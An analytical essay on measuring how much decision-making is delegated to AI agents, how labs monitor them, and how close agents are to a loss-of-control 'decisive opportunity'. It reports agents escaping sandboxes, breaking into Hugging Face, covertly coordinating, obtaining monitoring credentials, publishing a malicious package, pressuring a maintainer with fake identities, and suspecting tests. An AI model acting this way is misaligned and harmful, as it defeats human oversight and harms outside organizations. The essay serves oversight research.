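Usage records don't depend on people's memory. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (September 2025) reported that, in Anthropic's own traffic, 77% of companies' use of Claude through its API involved automation, often "full task delegation". This figure doesn't show who chose the task. If a company's script sends Claude 10,000 invoices to summarize, the company has delegated the summaries but still decides what work Claude does.

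Anthropic (2026) later added a measure of how much autonomy people gave Claude, starting with data from November 2025. It produces the measure by asking Claude set questions about anonymized transcripts. If the questions and the model that answers them stay the same, this could become a useful time series.

Some businesses make decisions that are easy to count. WeBuyCars, a South African used-vehicle trader, says its agents have bought more than 2,800 vehicles autonomously (Moyo, 2026, *AI agents moving faster than security can handle*). Its machine-learning and language-model systems set prices and decide what to buy with minimal human intervention. Of the four kinds of choice, the company sets the goal and the agents make many of the choices below it.

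This is more informative than a survey answer, because each purchase should leave a record with a price and, eventually, a resale value. But it is still the company's own claim, and the published total doesn't come with the number of vehicles the company bought overall. If WeBuyCars bought 28,000 vehicles over the same period, its agents made 10% of the purchases, and if it bought 5,600, they made half. "Minimal" intervention could also mean that an employee inspects every car before the company pays. WeBuyCars could make the total a useful indicator by publishing the share of vehicles it buys each quarter without a person agreeing to the price, and how often those vehicles sell at a loss compared with the ones its staff chose.

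The same article reports that Prosus, an international technology investor, added 37,000 AI agents to its business. This number is larger but much less informative, because it isn't tied to any specific decision that the agents make.

### Agents that work on AI

An agent inside an AI company may start experiments that use large amounts of computing power, edit the security software that restricts other agents, or write training code for the company's next model. A fault in any of this work could affect later, more capable systems, so who makes the decisions matters more here than when an agent is buying a car and might overpay.

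Outsiders can't learn from model tests which decisions are delegated to AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic published its most systematic evidence in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed three measurements: how much AI research and development (R&D) AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

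For the first, Anthropic built a prototype, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the scale's six levels, and the last column of the table adds what each level implies about the choices above.

| Level | What the AI does | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | People make every choice |
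| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | People choose the task and direct the method |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | People choose the task, and the AI makes most choices of method and step |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person | The AI also chooses the task |

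Anthropic estimated that under 1% of its AI R&D was at AL4 in February 2026 and 26% was in August. None of the work it measured had reached AL5.

At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, but a person still decides what to investigate. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates with staff on about 90%. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) explains that the 90% includes the 26%. So Claude collaborates without leading on roughly 64% of the work, and has a smaller role or none in the remaining 10% or less.

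### How far to trust the 26%

Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal documents. A rating model may give Claude too much credit, for example if Claude wrote the document that describes who did the work. Also, an agent leaves a transcript of everything it does, while two researchers who choose the next experiment over lunch may leave no record. The index could therefore overstate Claude's share of the work and miss some of the most important human decisions.

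A threshold can also exaggerate a rise. Suppose the rater estimates how much of each task Claude completes and counts anything over 80% as leading. If Claude's part in half of all tasks grows from 75% to 85%, the share of tasks it leads goes from zero to 50%, though its part in those tasks grew by only 10 points. Anthropic's index may not work exactly this way, but any scale with sharp levels can produce such jumps when many tasks are just below a boundary.

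These problems cast doubt on the exact size of the increase, but perhaps less on its direction. Anthropic could test the index by having outside researchers rate a random sample of tasks from February and August without knowing which month each task came from. It could also use the same version of the rating model for both months. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

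### Who can stop an agent at Anthropic

Anthropic also measures oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before it goes ahead. That month it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

"Decision" means something different here than in Anthropic's June study. The monitor deals with individual actions, which are mostly choices about which step to take. It could stop an agent from deleting a database, but it would be unlikely to react to a series of harmless actions that pursued the wrong research question.

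A second system looks for behaviour that develops more slowly, sometimes across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and a person sees about 50 of the highest-priority cases, after the agent has acted. People can overrule agents in other ways, such as by rejecting their code, but these figures show that software makes almost all of the decisions to stop individual actions.

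Who reviews code inside AI companies is also worth tracking closely, because the companies have a growing incentive to delegate review to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.5, and review makes up 80% of what remains. Almost any further time savings have to come from reviewing faster, reviewing less or letting an AI review.

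### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

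By that description, people still choose the goal and the task. They also often step in on the method, since OpenAI counted at least one intervention in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours. That count treats correcting a file name the same as changing the whole purpose of an experiment. A more useful count would sort interventions by the kind of choice the person changed.

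OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other and can't be used to rank the two companies. If a researcher gives an agent a two-line request, lets it work for an afternoon and corrects it once, the same job could count as "led" by AI on Anthropic's index and as needing intervention in OpenAI's data.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens. This is only partly reassuring, because decisions take few words. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code and 500 tokens recommending that the team drop one of two experiments, planning accounts for 0.25% of its output, but the recommendation, if followed, determines what the whole team works on next.

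Some delegation at OpenAI doesn't appear in any permission setting. When a researcher asks an agent instead of a colleague why an experiment failed, the agent's diagnosis influences what she tries next. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This would be a bigger change in who makes decisions. OpenAI could prepare by recording how many research questions its agents propose now and how often people accept or reject them.

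OpenAI has also shown that people can still overrule its agents on a large scale. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with extra restrictions. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Because researchers redirected most of the computing power, a tracker that recorded only the restriction on Astra would overstate how much the work slowed.

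### A check from outside

Before September, Anthropic's public case about automated R&D relied partly on its staff's opinions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the relevant part of Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

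METR then examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little human help.)

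METR's estimate measures the speed of progress, not who makes the decisions. Progress could become twice as fast while people still chose every research question, if agents ran the experiments faster. But the estimate is a partial check on the R&D Automation Index. If the index had jumped while the speed of progress stayed flat, its ratings would look suspicious, but the two moved in the same direction.

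Outsiders can't check the estimate very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster and so make the risks worse. He also wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

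### Common metrics and reporting rules

Researchers have proposed ways to make such disclosures comparable. Epoch AI designed its taxonomy because the standard US database of occupations describes research work too vaguely. For example, it lists "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as a task for computer scientists. Epoch AI's taxonomy separates activities such as choosing a research direction and building a dataset, so companies can rate each one. OpenAI and Anthropic both now use Epoch AI's work, but different parts of it.

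Some proposed metrics do not measure delegation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that companies compare progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI published its own figures as a first step. Perplexity could help governments see how fast models are improving, but a model's score would be the same whether people or agents had designed it.

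Much of what outsiders know depends on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges some early transparency mandates for frontier AI, but describes evidence on the automation of AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". It calls for more systematic collection of indicators. OpenAI wants a law requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing without one.

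Such a law would need to specify what to count. A short, fixed list of decisions would be easier to audit than an overall percentage, because an auditor could look up each case. For an AI company, it might look like this:

| Decision | What to report each quarter |
|---|---|
| Starting a training run above a set amount of computing power | Share of runs that no person agreed to individually |
| Changing software that monitors or restricts agents | Share of changes that no person read before they took effect |
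| Changing the next model's training code or data | Share of changes that no person read before they took effect |
| Continuing or dropping a line of research | Share of cases in which people considered only an agent's recommendation |

The list has to stay the same from quarter to quarter, with new decisions reported separately, or companies could lower the shares by adding trivial ones. The company should also report how often a person reversed an agent's choice. A fall in reversals could mean that agents were choosing better or that people had stopped checking. Planting a few bad recommendations, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its approval experiment, would help show which.

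McCandlish's objection would apply much less to these figures, because knowing the share of changes that nobody read would teach a competitor very little about how to train a better model.

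## Judging whether the gap to a decisive opportunity is closing

No single measurement can show how far today's agents are from a decisive opportunity, meaning a chance to take control in a way that people could not reverse. Knowing who approves training runs inside AI companies would help in judging this. Agents have gained tools, running time and authority since 2024, but much of that growth hardly affects the gap. For example, a million agents that can each reorder brake pads for one shop are not much closer to lasting control than a thousand of them.

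### Five conditions and how to measure them

The five conditions below are a proposed way of splitting a decisive opportunity into measurable parts. Agents would need enough reach, they would have to act before people could notice and stop them, and the harm would have to be irreversible. Coordination among copies and access to oversight or AI development aren't strictly necessary, but they make the other three conditions much easier to meet.

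| Condition | What to count | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Enough reach | Agents that can change their own permissions | Nobody regularly; one survey asked about write access to identity providers |
| Action too fast to stop | Time an agent needs for its worst action, against the time people need to notice and revoke its access | Nobody; some incident reports give dates |
| Irreversible harm | Vital systems that agents can change and that nobody has practised restoring | Nobody across companies |
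| Coordination among copies | Share of organizations in a critical sector where one developer's models have write access | Public data show only which developers' products a company uses |
| Access to oversight or AI development | Agents with write access to training, monitoring or security systems | AI companies presumably could count them, but publish no total |

If an agent can change its own permissions, the rest of its record is unreliable, as with the payments agent that could raise its own cap. The closest public figure on how common this is comes from Cybersecurity Insiders' survey, in which 8% of organizations had agents that could write to identity providers. A company should have few such agents, so a tracker can examine each one.

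For speed, the useful number is a margin:

margin = time the agent needs − (time to notice + time to revoke)

If the margin is negative, people can't stop the action once it has begun, and only a barrier set up beforehand will help. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how to calculate the margin. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents compromised the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. If the attack took two and a half days and OpenAI noticed eight days after it began, the margin was about minus five and a half days, not counting the time needed to revoke access.

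Hugging Face did better. It had already announced on 16 July that it had found and contained the intruder (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). The platform's own timeline, which covers a longer period, lists roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. A person checking the actions as they happened would have had about 22 seconds for each.

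Stopping an agent can be quick once someone notices a problem. When the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The time it takes to notice is harder to measure. An ordinary revocation drill doesn't measure it because everyone involved knows the drill is under way. A company could do so by having a harmless test agent start to misbehave without telling the people monitoring it.

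Irreversibility needs a narrower definition here than it does for everyday permissions. A sent email usually can't be taken back, so a count of all irreversible actions would consist largely of messages and small payments, which have nothing to do with lasting control. A more useful record would list the systems that many people depend on, such as power grids and payment clearing, and show which of them agents can change. Such a system should stop counting as a concern only after its operators have practised restoring it without the agents' help.

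To measure the risk that many copies of one model fail together, a tracker has to record which developers' models organizations use. Suppose agents can change the control systems of 30 out of 100 electricity companies. If ten developers supply three companies each, a fault in one developer's model affects three companies, but if one developer supplies all 30, the same fault could affect all of them within an hour. Nudge Security detected products from OpenAI and Anthropic at more than 90% of the organizations it monitors, but that shows only that someone there uses the products, not that an agent can change anything.

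Separate copies can also find one another. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes how OpenAI put its agents in separate sandboxes and expected them to work independently, but they found a way to communicate, divided the labour and shared discoveries. A tracker that relied on the design would have recorded these agents as isolated, so the record should include whether anyone has tested the isolation.

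*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) reports that the same agents got internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and later obtained credentials for the monitoring tool. This is an opinion article, not an incident report, but if its account is right, the agents had a way into part of the system that was supposed to reveal what they were doing.

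Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how a fault in an AI that works on AI development might carry over to later models. It assumes that the AI is highly capable and covertly pursues misaligned goals, but permission records can confirm only that it works on AI development. The map covers only pathways that an AI carries out without human involvement, so it leaves out people willingly handing over decisions. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists that "handoff" as a subject for later in the year.

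### Apollo Research's framework

Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook*, the source of the distinction between affordances and permissions, also tries to identify when access becomes dangerous. Stix and colleagues focus on what surrounds an AI system because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or how strong they would have to be. They add a third factor, the deployment context, which combines the environment the AI works in with what it is used for. An AI that transcribes old military documents and one that helps select military targets both work in a military environment, but only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context.

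A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and would be likely to spread, for example because the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research and development. One permission in a grid control room can matter more than fifty in a marketing department. A tracker therefore needs to count high-stakes deployments and record the affordances and permissions in each. Apollo doesn't publish such a count, and no other public source seems to exist.

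Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" if AI access and capabilities both keep growing. In this state, an advanced AI system has, or could acquire without help, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Society could reach this state because people grant AI systems too much access, or because an AI expands its own access.

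Apollo Research thinks competitive pressure makes this state hard to avoid, and that most paths out of it lead to loss of control unless safeguards keep working. It calls the period in which they work "suspended" loss of control, and compares each change in capabilities or permissions to another roll of the dice.

The conclusion depends on how the odds change over time. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance each year of getting past the safeguards. The chance that this happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the safeguards improve so that the annual chance halves every year, the chance that it ever happens is only about 2%. These numbers are invented, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate likelihoods. By recording both safeguards and permissions, a tracker could show which are growing faster and help establish which case is closer to the truth.

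The framework has two limits as a measure of the gap. First, it gives no threshold at which the state of vulnerability begins, and the access a system "could" get by itself is the hardest part to observe. Second, it leaves out human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity and persistence, from "Deviation", which is easy to contain, through "Bounded", which is hard to contain, to "Strict", which they identify mainly with human extinction. An AI that took over but left everyone alive would have used a decisive opportunity, yet that outcome has no obvious place on the scale.

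### The five warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, starts from what AI systems do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. They list seven indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, and call a documented case of one an indication:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals
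- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorized resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear and how often. There are five, above a baseline of zero.

| Level | What would put the world there |
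|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that act outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
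| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail and harm occurs at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position in February on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents Level 2, but one of them is hard to reconcile with that rating. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The Institute for Security and Technology found three indicators in this case, and its Level 3 criteria include two or more in the same system. It is unclear from the wording how many criteria a level requires, or when a test that affects real people counts as real use. The August rating also predates Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October,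 which included several cases from regular use.

Two careful raters could therefore reach different levels from the same incidents, so a tracker should publish the list of incidents and indicators along with the level. The number of incidents also depends on what companies look for and disclose. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations in six, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. These rates aren't comparable, because the British tests allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

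Sources disagree even on how many unsanctioned actions occurred in the British tests. The Institute for Security and Technology gives 17, while Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives 19. That article also notes that there is no common international record of such failures and near misses. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define "control incidents", which could at least give companies a shared category to report. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, by the head of the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council that would regularly assess the most dangerous plausible explanation of the warning signs.

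The levels count only misbehaviour. An agent that could shut down a country's power grid would leave the level at zero if it had never done anything wrong, and a weak chatbot that lied to a few customers could raise it to two. The levels are a useful supplement to a record of permissions, but they can't rule out a decisive opportunity.

### A scorecard

The first six rows below cover the kinds of access and autonomy described in earlier sections, and the last four relate directly to the gap. The last column gives suggested values that should prompt action, based on judgment rather than established thresholds.

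| Dimension | Latest value | Direction | Quality of evidence | Worrying value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended runs | About 42 minutes, which one Claude Code turn in a thousand exceeds (February 2026) | Up since September 2025, with a recent dip | Fair; one product, interactive sessions only | Runs lasting days that change vital systems with no check scheduled |
| Human checking | A classifier approves actions by default in most Claude Code sessions (November 2026) | Less checking by people | Good on settings, poor on what people see | No person sees irreversible actions in high-stakes settings beforehand |
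| Tools | Action tools are 65% of tool downloads (February 2026) | Up from 27% in November 2024 | Fair on direction; downloads aren't use | Agents routinely write their own tools, so counts no longer show what they can do |
| Infrastructure and data | 21.6% of Salt Security's customer environments have MCP infrastructure (August 2026) | Up from 16.7% in January | Weak; the customers may differ | Agents can change production systems at most operators of critical infrastructure |
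| Money | 0.15 to 1.9 million dollars of x402 payments apparently from agents (May 2025 to September 2026) | Unclear | Weak; depends on the screening rules | Agents hold funds that nobody can freeze and that would rent servers for months |
| Decisions | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Up from under 1% in February | Fair on direction, weak on size | Agents choose the research, and people approve it without seeing alternatives |
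| Changing own permissions | Agents can write to identity providers at 8% of surveyed organizations (2026) | Unknown | Weak; one survey | Any agent in a high-stakes setting that can widen its own access unnoticed |
| Time to notice | 8 days for OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack, 54 days for the Medicare portal | Unknown | Good dates, but only two cases | Longer than an agent needs to do irreversible harm |
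| Coordination | About 1,200 agents at OpenAI, according to Ravindran and Joshi | Unknown | One incident, no figures on frequency | Copies cooperate across several organizations before anyone notices |
| Oversight and AI development | Agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, according to Ravindran and Joshi | Unknown | Weak; one opinion article | Agents can change monitoring or training systems without a person reading the change |

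The rows with a known direction are the least useful for judging the gap. Researchers and companies have measured run times, downloads and Anthropic's research more than once, but nobody has published a series for the last four rows. Someone who looked only at the better data could conclude that access is growing steadily without learning whether a decisive opportunity is any closer.

### Why the rows shouldn't be averaged

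An overall score would hide the cases that matter most, though it would be easier to report. Suppose each row gets a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most dangerous. If nine rows improve by one point each and the row for oversight and AI development gets worse by five, the average improves by 0.4 points, even though an agent that can alter its own monitoring may be able to get around several of the other protections.

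Averages within a row are misleading for the same reason. If a company can stop nine agents in one minute each but needs two days for the tenth, the average is almost five hours, which is wrong for all ten. Stopping nine agents quickly does not help contain the tenth. Each row should therefore give the worst known case and name the system.

The worst case also tends to rise as auditors examine more systems, so the scorecard should say how many they examined. The worst values in different rows may come from different agents. A payroll agent might be able to move millions but need a clerk's consent for every transfer. Another agent might run for days with no supervision but only read weather data. The scorecard would show high reach and little supervision, although no single agent combines them. A tracker should also list deployments that meet several conditions at once, including groups of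 agents that could meet them together.

### The view that access grows by steps

The working group that advised the Institute for Security and Technology thought AI systems might slowly accumulate influence over social, economic and other decisions instead of suddenly "going rogue". If so, the gap would close gradually, and tracking could give people time to respond.

The best evidence for this view is that people have expanded many permissions in visible stages, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The summer's incidents also exposed weaknesses without any reported lasting harm.

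The main reply is that gradual growth may not prompt anyone to act. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost. If every new permission is only slightly riskier than the last, there may never be an obvious point to refuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale. A tracker can reduce this problem if its designers decide in advance which values would be worrying, as the scorecard is meant to do.

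If a new model could suddenly reach far more systems than the previous one without any new permissions, that would count against this view. A company could test for this by building a copy of its network, including the forgotten passwords and known weaknesses, and asking each new model to get into as many systems as it can. Results of 3, 4 and 5 systems for three successive models would support the gradual view, while 3, 4 and 40 would suggest that records of permissions give little warning. The copy and the starting credentials have to stay the same so that changes in the network don't affect the results.

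### The view that capable systems gain their own access

Others think the access people grant will matter less and less, because a capable enough AI will get access without permission. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure to agents that broke out and came back, Hindustan Times reports.

The strongest evidence is a comparison that OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the weakness in the sandbox wasn't new, and earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up, while later models got through. The models' reach grew without anyone granting them more access, as this view predicts.

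The Anthropic incidents show how an agent can work around a missing permission. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI, the Python package registry, and getting one required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email provider and registered. Its malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude had reasoned that this would be an actual attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged.

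But people had left openings in each of these cases. The Institute for Security and Technology found that in all the incidents, some safety classifiers were off, nobody monitored the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Without that route, they would have had far fewer ways to reach other organizations. In the British test, one maintainer's refusal was enough to keep the malicious code out. The evidence so far shows that strong models can exploit poor barriers, but it doesn't show that permissions and barriers have stopped mattering.

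The view that the gap is closing would lose support if several generations of stronger models got no further than their predecessors in a well-secured copy of a network. A year without reported incidents would be much weaker evidence against it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities, so fewer reports could mean that people are missing more incidents.

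A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested. Evaluators therefore have reason to tell the model to try as hard as it can in a network test, so that the result shows what it can reach. A model that wanted to hide its abilities might still hold back, and the test wouldn't show what the model would do unprompted.

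### The view that liability and reliability slow delegation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process, with adoption as slow and uncertain as it was for earlier technologies. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. On this view, a company that has to answer for its agent's mistakes won't hand over high-stakes decisions until the agent is reliable, and a good test score doesn't show that it is. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they co-authored recommends measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged.

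Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes an argument that distinguishes intelligence from power. On this view, intelligence alone doesn't give an AI control over its environment, so the emphasis should move from aligning models to making whole systems safe.

The best evidence comes from ordinary companies. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports a survey of 500 large firms by Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. However, companies may give agents more access than they are comfortable with, and surveys by security companies have found much wider access. Infosys isn't a neutral source either, because it sells services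 to companies that are adopting AI.

The most serious reply is that caution at ordinary companies may not protect against the most dangerous deployments. AI companies give agents access to training code and large amounts of computing power, and they have strong reasons to move quickly. If 499 of 500 firms kept their agents on simple tasks and the other let its agents redesign its security systems, the survey result would still look reassuring. The Hugging Face attack is also a reason to be cautious about relying on liability, because OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's systems.

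Critics also doubt that slow adoption means small effects. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that chief executives might defer to AI on high-level strategy even if it remained a narrow tool. A tracker that looked only for agents with write access would miss that influence, because the executive would still formally make every decision.

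Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since addressed the summer's incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They call their position a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which they say has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Their view is compatible with agents breaking out of poorly secured tests. It would count against their view if grid operators, hospitals or clearing banks gave agents unsupervised write access while the agents' measured error rates remained high, or if a company's agent caused an expensive accident and neither that company nor its competitors then cut back agents' permissions.
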